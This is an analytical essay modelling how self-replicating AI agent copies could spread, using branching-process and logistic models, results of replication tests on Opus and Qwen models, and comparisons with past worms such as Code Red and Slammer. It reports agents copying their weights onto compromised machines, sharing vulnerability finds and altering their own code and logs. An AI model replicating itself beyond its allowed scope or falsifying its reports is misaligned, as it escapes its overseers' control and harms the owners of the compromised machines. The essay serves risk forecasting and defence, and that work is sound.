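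Their formulas also give the time by which lines die out. With an *R* of 1.5 and an average life of 10 days, 44% of all lines have died out by day 10 and 61% by day 30, and 67% eventually do. A line still active after 30 days has an 85% chance of never dying out, compared with 33% at the start. This is encouraging for defenders who can act in the first few weeks, though they would have to know that the copies exist.

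The negative binomial distribution allows for still more unevenness. The smaller its second parameter, *k*, the fewer copies produce most of the successors. A *k* of 1 gives the geometric distribution, and a very large *k* gives the Poisson. The generating function is *G*(*s*) = (1 + *R*(1 − *s*)/*k*)^(−*k*). *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) fitted this distribution to infectious diseases and estimated a *k* of about 0.16 for SARS, where a few patients caused most of the infections. With a *k* of 0.1, about three quarters of copies leave no successor, so a single copy rarely starts a lasting line.

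The average number of copies in each generation depends only on *R*, so when fewer lines survive, the survivors must be larger on average. In later generations, the average surviving line is about 15 times as large as the average over all lines when *k* is 0.1, but only 1.7 times as large under the Poisson distribution. When unevenness is high, most releases therefore die out and a few grow surprisingly quickly.

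Nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI copies, and tests with one target per run can't measure it. I would guess it is low, since one copy might land on a closely watched server and another in a neglected network full of similar machines.

Records of past worms are hard to use as evidence on this point. Wang, Chen and Chen (2010), in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, modelled the tree of which machine infects which. They found that half of infected machines had infected no others and over 98% had infected at most five, while a few had infected many. But in their model, infected machines are never removed and each is equally likely to cause the next infection. The unevenness comes entirely from how long each machine has been infected, because at any moment many are newly infected and have had little time to infect others.

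We can't estimate *R* from a complete tree either, because the average number of successors per copy is always just below 1, whatever *R* was when the outbreak began. If one copy starts an outbreak that totals 100 copies, those copies have 99 successors between them, an average of 0.99. To estimate *R*, we have to follow early copies over their whole lives, while usable machines are still plentiful.

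The table's last two columns show the effect of starting with several copies. If their lines of descent are independent, the probability that all of them die out is the single-copy probability raised to the power of the number of copies. The extinction probability falls below 5% with 4 starting copies under the Poisson distribution, 8 under the geometric and 43 under the negative binomial with a *k* of 0.1. The chance of early extinction is therefore reassuring for an accidental release of one copy, but much less so for a deliberate launch, since whoever is responsible can start many copies or try again.

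### Outbreaks below the threshold

A single starting copy produces *R* successors on average, those produce *R*² in the next generation, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first copy, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). That is 2 copies for an *R* of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. With several starting copies, we multiply this total by their number.

Outbreak sizes vary widely around these averages. With Poisson offspring and an *R* of 0.9, the first copy leaves no successor 41% of the time, yet the average outbreak has 10 copies, with a standard deviation of 30. An outbreak of a hundred machines therefore doesn't prove that *R* is above 1. When *R* is exactly 1, the line still dies out with certainty, but the average total is infinite because very large outbreaks are not rare enough to keep it finite.

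Reducing *R* can be worthwhile even when *R* is already below the threshold, since a cut from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the average outbreak ten times smaller. A lower *R* also ends outbreaks sooner. In the model of Altman and colleagues, a line with an *R* of 0.8 and an average life of 10 days per copy lasts about 20 days on average.

### The scan limit for Code Red

For the Code Red worm, the threshold gives a practical limit on how many scans each infected machine can make. Code Red picked internet addresses at random, and Sellke and colleagues put the number of vulnerable machines at 360,000 among the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses, so one scan in 11,930 would reach a vulnerable machine. They assume that every such scan infects the machine, so *p* is 1, and *R* is the number of scans an infected machine makes divided by 11,930. The worm is certain to die out if no machine makes more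 than 11,930 scans before its removal. For SQL Slammer, the limit is 35,791 scans, based on their figure of 120,000 vulnerable machines.

*R* depends on how many scans an infected machine makes before someone cleans it. At six scans a second, a machine takes 33 minutes to make the 11,930 scans that bring *R* to 1, and if it runs for a whole day, *R* is about 43. A stealthier version that made one scan a minute would take more than eight days to make 11,930 scans. Its slower scanning would give people more time to find the infected machines, but if nobody cleaned them within that time, its *R* would also exceed 1.

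Sellke and colleagues propose counting how many different addresses each machine contacts over several weeks, and taking it offline for a thorough check when it reaches a limit. With a limit of 10,000, Code Red's *R* would be 0.84. Starting from ten infected machines, the outbreak would reach about 60 machines on average, no more than 150 with 95% probability, and fewer than 360 with 99% probability. A thousand simulated outbreaks matched these predictions closely. (Their formula for the variance leaves out a factor of *R*, so the standard deviation they report as 45 should be about 41.)

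In 30 days of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% of the computers contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A limit of 5,000 addresses would have affected none of them, and it would have held the Code Red worm to 27 machines or fewer with 95% probability.

The same limit might not stop AI copies. When attempts can fail, a copy can try up to 1/(*vp*) machines before *R* exceeds 1. If one machine in a thousand is usable and *p* is 0.33, this safe limit is about 3,000, so a limit of 5,000 would leave *R* at 1.65. An agent that can exploit many kinds of flaw can use a larger share of machines than a worm built around one, which lowers the safe limit further. If copies somehow started with the addresses of usable machines, as the agents in Palisade's tests did, the safe limit would be three.

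### Where AI copies break the assumptions

The Galton–Watson process assumes that copies act independently, that usable machines never run out and that conditions stay constant. These assumptions were reasonable for the first hours of Code Red, whose copies were identical and didn't cooperate. They are more doubtful for AI agents, and independence is probably the most doubtful.

Crawley and Tanaka model AI copies that share what they learn and compare them with copies whose attempts are independent. In the independent case, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* copies on average, and a fraction *μ* of copies disappears in the time one attempt takes. The population grows if *R* = *κq*/*μ* is above 1, whatever the number of copies.

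In the collaborative case, all *N* copies work on one joint attempt, and its chance of success rises with *N*. The population therefore grows only above a critical size. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to replace its losses, so a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see only decline. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so a group of more than 463 grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

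The figure of 463 is illustrative and depends heavily on how much collaboration helps. If each doubling reduced failures by 4.7%, the critical size would be about 86, and if it reduced them by 1.2%, about 13,400. The result also depends on a joint success adding copies in proportion to the size of the group. If a success added a fixed number instead, losses would overtake additions as the group grew, and the population would level off.

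Some collaboration of this kind has already happened. Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents shared discoveries about vulnerabilities on a message board they had set up. They also note that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, so we can't yet estimate a critical size for real systems.

Copies' chances of survival can depend on one another even if the copies don't deliberately cooperate. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, attacks that used login details often depended on whether an agent had already found them on another machine, so one success made others more likely. Links like this make several starting copies more likely to survive than the table suggests. Removals that hit many copies at once make them less likely to survive than the table suggests, because ten copies in one cloud account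 may be little safer than one.

Copies can also reduce each other's spread. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied malicious code that spreads when coding agents imitate tools in a shared library and save their own versions there. The agents don't copy themselves, but the calculation is very similar. The reproduction number is the chance that an agent copies a tool it retrieves, times how often agents retrieve the tool, times the share of new tools that stay in the library. The code died out with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied it 67% of the time, but kept spreading with Gemma4, which copied it 60% of the time.

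The branching model had predicted that it would spread with DeepSeek too. Wu and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's tools suited only a narrow set of tasks, so the copies crowded each other out. They had measured how often agents retrieved a tool without this competition, and the rate fell once there were many copies. Something similar could happen if AI copies compete for the same few GPU servers.

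The supply of usable machines is limited, but a branching process ignores the targets already used up. Altman and colleagues prove that, in their model, it therefore gives an upper bound on the spread. The bound is close while most targets remain and becomes steadily less accurate as they run out. With an initial *R* of 1.5, a copy no longer replaces itself on average once more than a third of the usable machines are gone. In the 33-machine network, the number of machines running copies grew roughly linearly at first and then slowed, whereas growth would have sped up if the copies had been independent and had unlimited targets. One possible reason is that several copies kept working on the same few machines.

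Conditions will also change during an outbreak, as owners patch their machines, defenders learn what to look for and later copies turn out weaker or stronger than the first. A forecaster can recalculate *R* for each period, but the extinction probabilities in the table apply only if *R* stays at 1.5. If *R* later drops below 1 for good, the copies will eventually die out, though possibly after reaching many machines.

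## Growth over time and weaker copies

The reproduction number *R* is the number of successors a copy makes, regardless of when they appear. A copy that makes two successors in an hour and one that makes two in a year both have an *R* of 2, but the first could lead to a thousand copies in ten hours, while the second would need ten years. To forecast speed, we also need the generation time, which is the time between the start of a copy and the start of a copy it makes. Epidemiologists call this the generation interval, and *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* describes it as the link between the reproduction number and the rate of spread.

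*The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) describes population growth using two clocks, one that counts generations and one that counts hours. A population that grows on one clock also grows on the other, because it grows over time exactly when *R* is above 1. How fast it grows over time also depends on the generation times.

### From *R* to a doubling time

During early growth, the number of copies is roughly proportional to e^(*rt*), where *t* is time and *r* is the exponential growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/*r*, or about 0.69/*r*, so a growth rate of 0.05 per day means doubling every 14 days. The Euler–Lotka equation connects *r* to *R*:

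*R* × (average of e^(−*rτ*)) = 1

Here *τ* is the generation time, and the average covers all the successors a copy makes. The factor e^(−*rτ*) accounts for population growth. Copies that are *τ* days old come from a time when there were fewer copies, so they contribute less to the current total of new ones. Solving the equation gives the growth rate *r* at which parents of all ages together produce exactly enough new copies to sustain that rate.

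If every generation takes the same time *T*, the equation becomes *R* = e^(*rT*), the form that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses. The doubling time is then *T* × ln 2/ln *R*. If generation times vary, epidemiologists often describe them with a gamma distribution with shape *a*, rate *b* and mean *a*/*b*. The growth rate is then *b*(*R*^(1/*a*) − 1), as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains. For a given *R* above 1 and a given mean, more variable generation times mean faster growth, because successors produced early soon produce their own. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (2018) warns that assuming too much variation therefore makes the estimated growth rate too high.

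The timing can matter a great deal. In all three cases below, *R* is 1.5 and copies last 10 days on average.

| When a copy makes its successors | Average generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end of day 10 | 10 days | 17 days |
| At a steady rate, with the same risk of removal every day | 10 days | 14 days |
| At a steady rate for exactly 10 days | 5 days | 8 days |

The second row matches the geometric offspring distribution, where a single copy's line dies out 67% of the time, and the third matches the Poisson distribution, where it dies out 42% of the time. The replicator in the third row is more likely to survive and also doubles almost twice as fast.

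When *R* is large, the lifetime of a copy barely affects how fast the population grows. With 20 tries a day on usable machines and a 10-day life, Qwen3.6-27B has an *R* of 66, and its population doubles in just under three hours. A 20-day life would raise *R* to 132 but barely change the doubling time, because the successors a copy makes after day 10 would be very few compared with the descendants of its early ones.

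These formulas describe only the middle part of an outbreak. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) applies them when there are enough cases that chance extinction no longer matters but the cases are still a small fraction of the population. Growth that is roughly linear from the start, as in the 33-machine experiment by Guan and colleagues, has no constant doubling time.

### Rebuilding the 13,000

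A simple model comes close to the result that Palisade Research's simulator gave for Opus 4.6. In the model, every copy makes one attempt per 45-minute round, targets never run out, and nobody removes any copies. Each copy produces 0.81 new copies per round on average, so the total grows by a factor of 1.81. After 12 hours, or 16 rounds, one copy becomes about 13,300 (1.81¹⁶).

*R* is infinite in this model because each copy lasts forever and keeps making successors, but the growth rate is finite. If the population grows by a factor *x* per round, the Euler–Lotka equation becomes *p*/*x* + *p*/*x*² + *p*/*x*³ + … = 1, which gives *x* = 1 + *p*, or 1.81.

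This reconstruction may differ from what the simulator does. Palisade's announcement doesn't give the time per attempt, so the 45 minutes is the midpoint of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report for a replication. Matching one number is also weak confirmation, because a single random run of this model would typically differ from the average by about a third.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's success rate, 65% to 90%, gives anything from about 3,000 to 29,000 copies. The time per attempt matters even more:

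| Time per attempt | Full rounds in 12 hours | Copies at a success rate of 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 1.5 million |
| 45 minutes | 16 | 13,300 |
| 50 minutes | 14 | 4,000 |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 1,200 |

The 50 minutes is The Decoder's average for a successful hop by Qwen3.6-27B. Failed attempts may take more or less time than successful ones, so a forecast should use the average time over all attempts.

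Variation in the time per attempt also affects the forecast. If attempts averaged 45 minutes but followed an exponential distribution, where many finish almost immediately and a few take hours, the expected total would be about 425,000. A forecaster who chose that distribution for convenience would overestimate the total by a factor of 32. The distribution is unrealistic for a process that has to move 119 gigabytes, and variation within the reported range of 30 to 60 minutes would have a much smaller effect.

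### When the copies are weaker than the original

The larger problem is that 1.81 applies to every copy only if every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6. Opus installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which are less capable and have a success rate of 19%. To account for this difference, we need a branching process with two types, in which an individual's type determines how many successors of each type it produces.

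Suppose one Opus agent keeps running throughout and makes one attempt per round, as does every Qwen copy. The mean matrix lists what each individual contributes, on average, to the next round:

| | Opus agents in the next round | Qwen copies in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Each Opus agent | 1 | 0.81 |
| Each Qwen copy | 0 | 1.19 |

After the first round there are 0.81 Qwen copies on average. After the second there are 0.81 × 1.19 + 0.81 = 1.77, because the existing copies multiply by 1.19 and Opus adds another 0.81. After the third there are 1.77 × 1.19 + 0.81 = 2.92. After *n* rounds the number is

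0.81 × (1.19ⁿ − 1)/0.19

which comes to about 65 after 16 rounds. If Qwen copies succeed only 9% of the time, as they did at the second hop of Palisade's chain tests, the total is about 27.

| Time | Every copy as good as Opus | Qwen copies at 19% | Qwen copies at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 hours | 11 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 6 hours | 115 | 13 | 8.9 |
| 9 hours | 1,240 | 30 | 16 |
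| 12 hours | 13,300 | 65 | 27 |

The first column of results includes the original agent, and the other two count only Qwen copies. At 19%, the doubling time settles at about three hours, compared with 53 minutes in the Opus-only model. After 24 hours there would be about 1,100 Qwen copies, compared with about 176 million if every copy were as good as Opus.

The launching agent's skill affects these results surprisingly little. A Qwen agent starting alone would reach 16 copies in twelve hours. Having Opus at work the whole time raises that total about fourfold but doesn't change the eventual growth rate. That rate is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population grows each round once its mix of types settles. Here the eigenvalues are the two numbers on the diagonal, 1 and 1.19. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025)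 similarly defines the reproduction number for populations with several groups as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but that matrix counts successors per generation instead of per round.

The choice of model to install matters more. If Opus installed Qwen3.6-27B just as reliably, and those copies kept their 33% success rate, there would be about 230 copies after twelve hours. Nobody has published a test of that combination.

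The gap between the two forecasts widens if some copies disappear. Suppose a quarter of all copies are lost in each round. If every copy is as good as Opus, the population still grows by a factor of 1.56 per round and reaches about 1,200 in twelve hours. The number of Qwen copies would fall by 6% per round on their own. A single persistent Opus agent would keep replacing them, but their average number would never exceed 14. Anthropic could stop that agent by closing the account it runs on, and the outbreak would then eventually end.

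There are two ways to defend the 13,000. One is to assume that an Opus agent directs the attacks from every new machine over the internet. The growth factor of 1.81 might then be right, but the installed Qwen models would have no role in the spread, and Anthropic could stop all of it from one place. The better defence is that Palisade tested Opus partly to see what open-weight models might do once they catch up. Air and colleagues call the closed models' results an estimated upper bound on what open-weight models will achieve as they approach the frontier. The 13,000 is then a projection for a future open-weight model as good at this task as Opus 4.6. The 65 is closer to what the models in the test could have done, though both figures assume unlimited, undefended targets.

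Guan and colleagues' worm also produced two kinds of copy. On machines with a suitable GPU, it could install its own language model, while its copies on other machines relied on a model running elsewhere. In a separate test that gave the agent administrator access from the start, 69% of 32 attempts produced a copy with its own working model, and 94% produced at least a copy that relied on a model on another machine. A forecast that used the 94% for self-contained copies would overestimate their growth. The dependent copies stop working if they lose their connection to a model, so a forecast can't treat them as independent lines.

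### 19%, 9% and 6%

In Palisade's chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6% over successive generations. The first drop is only borderline evidence of a change, and the second is well within sampling error. The stage results suggest that something did change, but not the ability to break in.

| | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Original | First-generation copy | Second-generation copy |
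| Runs without a refusal | 47 of 124 | 114 of 114 | 94 of 421 |
| Gained full control of the target | 30 of 47 (64%) | 107 of 114 (94%) | 90 of 94 (96%) |
| Working copy, once in full control | 9 of 30 (30%) | 10 of 107 (9%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Working copy, excluding refusals | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| Working copy, counting refusals | 7% | 9% | 1.4% |

Later copies broke in more often than the original did, but each hop used a different application with a different flaw, and the later flaws may have been easier to exploit. Because the targets differed, neither the higher break-in rate nor the falling replication rate shows whether later copies were more or less capable than the original. To separate the copies' ability from the targets' difficulty, Palisade would have needed to run the original against the second and third targets as well.

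The refusals also make any trend hard to see. If we count them, the success rate rises slightly at the second hop and then falls at the third. If we exclude them, we are left with 38% of the runs at the first hop, all of the runs at the second and 22% at the third, and these runs may have had different prompts from the refused ones.

To continue the chain, the researchers saved a snapshot of the target machine after a successful run and used it as the attacker for the next hop. All runs from one snapshot share its quirks, so we learn more from a hundred of them about that installation than about second-generation copies in general. Snapshots also come only from successful runs, and in most tests the researchers' own software started the next agent. A copy that could answer requests but would never have launched an attack by itself could therefore count as a capable attacker at the next hop.

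The best evidence for real deterioration comes from the runs in which the weights had already reached the target. The original got the model working in 9 of 9 such runs, the first-generation copy in 10 of 22 and the second-generation copy in 6 of 16. If the first two were equally good at this, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 200, although picking the most striking stage after seeing the results overstates the evidence. The type of flaw in the web application shouldn't matter much by then. The copies may have done worse because they had to reproduce an installation that another agent had put together, while the original ran on one the researchers had prepared. Air and colleagues note that agents set up each copy with different file locations, startup scripts and configuration formats. The target machines may also have differed in ways that made the last steps harder,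 so I wouldn't rely much on this explanation without a test designed for it.

### Seven generations deep

In the reconstruction, the average copy after twelve hours is about seven generations from the original. The expected number of copies in generation *g* after *n* rounds is C(*n*, *g*) × *p*^*g*, where C(*n*, *g*) is the number of ways to choose the *g* rounds when copying took place. The average depth is therefore *np*/(1 + *p*), or 7.2 for 16 rounds at 81%. Only 3% of the copies are within three generations of the original, the furthest Palisade's chains went. The third-generation copies in those chains never attacked anything, because the researchers ended the chains at that point.

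The two-type forecast relies much less on untested generations because less successful copies produce a shallower family tree. The tree's average depth is 2.7 generations, and about three quarters of its copies are within three generations of the Opus agent. The projection with the largest total therefore extrapolates furthest beyond the evidence.

Guan and colleagues observed longer lines of copies, which reached five generations on average and seven in two of their 15 runs. But copies in those runs sent their reasoning requests back up the chain to a shared pool of models, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether self-contained copies keep working after seven installations.

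A complete copy of the weights is identical to the original, so any loss of ability has to come from something else, such as a faulty installation, a slower machine, an altered prompt or a switch to a smaller model. How much these problems matter depends on whether descendants inherit them. If one in ten of Opus's new copies can't reproduce and the rest are as good as their parent, the total after twelve hours falls from 13,300 to about 7,100. If instead every copy has a success rate 10% lower than its parent's (81%, then 73%, then 66%, and so on), the total falls to about 2,200, because the losses accumulate from one generation to the next.

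Selection works in the opposite direction. If some copies have better settings and pass them on, their descendants make up a growing share of the population. Suppose half of all lines succeed 10% of the time and the other half 28%, for an average of 19%. After 16 rounds there are 28 copies for each one at the start, compared with 16 if all lines had succeeded 19% of the time, and 92% of the copies belong to the better lines. Öcal and Stumpf describe the same effect in terms of ancestry, with a typical individual descending from unusually successful ancestors. A forecast based on the average new copy will therefore be too low if the differences between copies are large and heritable.

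Copies can also inherit their speed. If two lines have the same *R*, the one with shorter generations grows faster and takes over when *R* is above 1, but dies out sooner when *R* is below 1. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* studies this kind of selection in variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. It suggests that the AI copies left after a successful clean-up might mostly be slow ones.

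There is some evidence that AI copies can differ in heritable ways. Guan and colleagues saw agents rewrite their own code after failed attempts, and in Anthropic's experiments small models did better when earlier copies had left them notes. We can't tell from either result how often such changes help or how reliably later copies inherit them. Zhou and Freeman expect doubling times of days on small devices, but they also found that small models make mistakes when they have to combine all the steps, which gives faults many chances to accumulate.

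### What tests of longer chains should record

The most useful addition would be a control in which testers run the original and its later copies against the same targets, with the same prompts and hardware, so that only the generation differs. Each generation should also include copies from several separate lines, because testers following a single line can't tell a general decline from the effect of one bad installation.

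For every attempt, they should record:

- which copy made it, and which copy made that one
- when it began and ended, including attempts that failed
- whether the agent refused
- which model it installed, and what changed in the prompt, notes, code or settings
- whether the new copy went on to make an attempt without help

The start and end times would give the generation-time distribution used in the Euler–Lotka equation, and the last item would identify copies that work but don't reproduce. Testers can't rely on the agents' own logs for any of this. Guan and colleagues checked their agents' logs against direct probes of each machine, because an agent that can change its code can also change what it reports.

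Longer chains would also make a gradual decline easier to detect. Suppose the success rate starts at 81% and falls by 10% of its value each generation. Testers who compared the original with a second-generation copy, using 36 runs of each, would miss the decline about two times in three. They would need about 125 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting it. By the seventh generation the success rate would have fallen to 39%, and fewer than 20 runs each of the original and the seventh-generation copy would give the same chance.

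## What past computer worms show

Exponential growth slows once usable machines become scarce, and several computer worms reached that point within hours or minutes. Researchers recorded those outbreaks in enough detail to test a simple model of the slowdown, which fit some worms well and others poorly. The record is biased toward worms that spread widely, because those are usually the only ones anyone studies.

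### The logistic model

Staniford posted a first version of the model to a mailing list about eight hours after the Code Red worm stopped spreading, and described it as "late night, hasty math" (*Code-Red*, 2001). *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) gives the full version.

Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines, *a* the fraction of them that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, a fraction *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have it, so each infected machine adds only *K*(1 − *a*) per hour. There are *Na* infected machines, and in a short time d*t* they add

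*N* d*a* = *Na* × *K*(1 − *a*) d*t*

Dividing both sides by *N* and d*t* gives the logistic equation:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a*(1 − *a*)

Its solution is *a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*))), an S-shaped curve in which *T* is the time when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. While *a* is small, growth is exponential at rate *K*, so the doubling time is ln 2/*K*. As *a* approaches 1, nearly every attempt hits a machine that already has the worm. The model doesn't include removing the worm from machines, so the curve can only rise.

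For a worm that tries random internet addresses, three things set *K*:

*K* = scans per hour × (*N*/2³²) × success rate per attempt

This is the same product of attempts, usable share and success rate as in *R*, but without the time before removal. With six scans a second, 360,000 vulnerable machines and a success rate of 1, Code Red's *K* is 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues also got 1.8 when they fitted the curve to traffic at one site. The agreement may be partly luck, because Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, observed about 11 probes a second from each infected machine, which would make *K* 3.3.

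The timing also fits well. Starting from one machine, a worm with a *K* of 1.8 needs about 7.1 hours to infect half of 360,000 machines, including 5.1 hours to infect the first 10,000. Moore and colleagues saw the spread begin at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve reaches its halfway point 6.9 hours later.

*N* therefore affects how fast a worm spreads as well as how far. If there are half as many vulnerable machines, a random scanner takes twice as long to find each one, so its doubling time also doubles.

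Published doubling times for these worms can be too long. CAIDA (2003), an internet measurement group in San Diego, estimated that the Slammer worm had a growth rate *K* of 7 per minute, and equated this with doubling every 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is 1/*K*, the time in which the number of infected machines grows by a factor of 2.7. The doubling time is ln 2/*K*, or about 6 seconds. The 37 minutes often given for Code Red seems to contain the same error, since a *K* of 1.8 per hour means doubling every 23 minutes. A forecaster who compared AI copies with the published figures would think the old worms spread more slowly than they did.

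### Seven outbreaks

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. At its peak on 19 July 2001, it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. Growth was already slowing by midnight UTC, when the copies stopped spreading, as programmed, and switched to attacking the White House website. Copies on some machines with wrong clocks kept spreading, which let the worm spread widely again from 1 August, when its next programmed spreading period began.

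Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but didn't reduce the worm's reach, because by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*).

In March 2004, the Witty worm exploited a firewall flaw present on only about 12,000 machines. It overwrote random parts of the disks of the machines it infected. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) found that half the infected machines had stopped transmitting within twelve hours. They attributed this mainly to the worm crashing them.

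Conficker began to spread in November 2008. On its first big day, CAIDA saw the number of machines scanning rise in an S-curve to a peak of 114,911 in one hour. Estimates of the worm's eventual size vary widely. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 to 15 million infected machines and has data on about 25 million victims. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number at over 6 million around April 2010. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders redirected the worm's communications to their own servers, although its operators had abandoned it.

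Mirai infected cameras, routers and other connected devices, starting from a single host on 1 August 2016. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. At that rate, one infected machine would become about 57,000 in 20 hours, close to the nearly 65,000 that eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives for the same period. The total then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that it reached a peak of 600,000 by late November. By then, other people had adapted Mirai's published code to attack more kinds of device. A model with a fixed *N* can't produce that second rise.

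WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment in May 2017. According to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), it reached about 230,000 systems, and an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours.

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, by using developers' accounts to publish infected versions of their packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked further infected uploads, but a second version of the worm appeared in November. Shai-Hulud's reach is hard to compare with that of the other worms because one package may be installed on many machines or on none.

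| Worm | Early doubling time | Reach | What slowed or ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 minutes | 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours | Few targets left, then a programmed stop |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 seconds | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within 10 minutes | Full network links, then few targets left |
| Witty, 2004 | About 4 minutes | About 12,000 machines, most within 45 minutes | Few targets left, then crashed hosts |
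| Conficker, from 2008 | No reliable figure | 7 to 15 million machines | Slow clean-up over many years |
| Mirai, 2016 | 76 minutes | 65,000 devices in 20 hours, 600,000 at its peak | Levelled off twice, then fell to 100,000 by February 2017 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No reliable figure | About 230,000 systems | Accidental kill switch |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No reliable figure | Over 500 packages | Removal from the library |

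The doubling times for Code Red and Slammer are ln 2/*K*, using the estimates above. Witty's is based on Shannon and Moore's figure of 970 packets a second for an average infected machine at the height of the spread. Cloudflare's figure for Mirai comes from its own monitoring.

In this table, a worm's speed is a poor guide to how many machines it infected. Witty doubled about five times as fast as Code Red but infected a thirtieth as many machines, because so few machines had the flaw it exploited.

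How the Witty worm started is still disputed. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and concluded that the worm's author had a list of targets or had already broken into those machines. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) rejects that explanation. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, believe the author deliberately targeted a US military base. But they note that some of the vulnerable products could be infected by traffic they were only monitoring, so a single packet might have infected many machines at once.

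The head start, whatever its cause, helped Witty spread faster but not to many more machines. In the logistic model, at 970 packets a second, Witty grows from the 160 machines seen after half a minute to 95% of the 12,000 in about 45 minutes, which matches the observed peak. Starting from one machine, it would have taken about 76 minutes.

### A prediction from 2002

Staniford and colleagues argued that a worm could infect nearly all vulnerable machines within minutes, before anyone had seen this happen. They simulated a worm that made 100 scans a second, with 300,000 machines vulnerable to it. With random scanning, it infected nearly all of them in just under an hour, consistent with the logistic model's 52 minutes for 99.99%. When the worm started with a list of 10,000 addresses and its copies avoided repeating each other's scans, the time fell to about 15 minutes. They also calculated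 that a worm with an almost complete list of targets could finish in under thirty seconds.

The paper met with some scepticism, according to Bradner (2003), who thought it was more than vindicated when Slammer appeared the following January. Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, far too fast for anyone to intervene, as the paper had warned.

Slammer was fast for a different reason, though. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports no sign of a prepared list, but Slammer scanned much faster than the simulated worm, averaging about 4,000 scans a second in its early growth. It could do this because it sent itself in a single packet and didn't have to wait for a reply from each address, as Code Red did. The prediction was right about the timescale and the futility of a human response, but it was based on a more sophisticated worm. None of the outbreaks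 in the table tests the thirty-second version.

I think the prediction did well largely because the researchers knew how many web servers were online and how quickly a connection could carry scans, and had measured the growth of a real worm a year earlier. The corresponding figures for AI copies, such as the number of usable machines and the time it takes to find one, are mostly guesses.

### Where the simple model failed

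Slammer followed the model for only about 40 seconds. With a *K* of 7 per minute, it should have reached 90% of its targets in about two minutes. But after roughly three minutes, its total scanning rate levelled off at 55 million scans a second because the networks had run out of bandwidth. Vern Paxson explained on a mailing list that one infected machine could often fill its site's connection, so infecting more machines behind that connection did not increase the scanning rate.

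At 4,000 scans a second each, about 14,000 machines would produce all 55 million scans a second. If 75,000 machines shared that capacity, each would average only about 730. New infections no longer increased the total rate, so growth stopped being exponential. At 55 million random scans a second, a worm would still find 90% of the remaining vulnerable machines in about three minutes, which is consistent with the ten minutes observed.

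Code Red II, an unrelated worm from August 2001, aimed seven out of eight scans at addresses near its own. Vulnerable machines tend to cluster, so *K* was high in some networks and low in others, and Staniford and colleagues considered such a worm much harder to model. It was also harder to observe. Moore and colleagues monitored a large block of unused addresses, which had no infected machines nearby and so received only the scans aimed at the whole internet. They saw no rise in scanning when Code Red II appeared.

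The assumption of a constant *K* also failed because the number of active machines varied with the time of day. During Code Red's second outbreak, it rose sharply at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server and switched them off when they went home. Conficker had a daily cycle too. A forecast fitted to the morning's growth would overestimate growth overnight.

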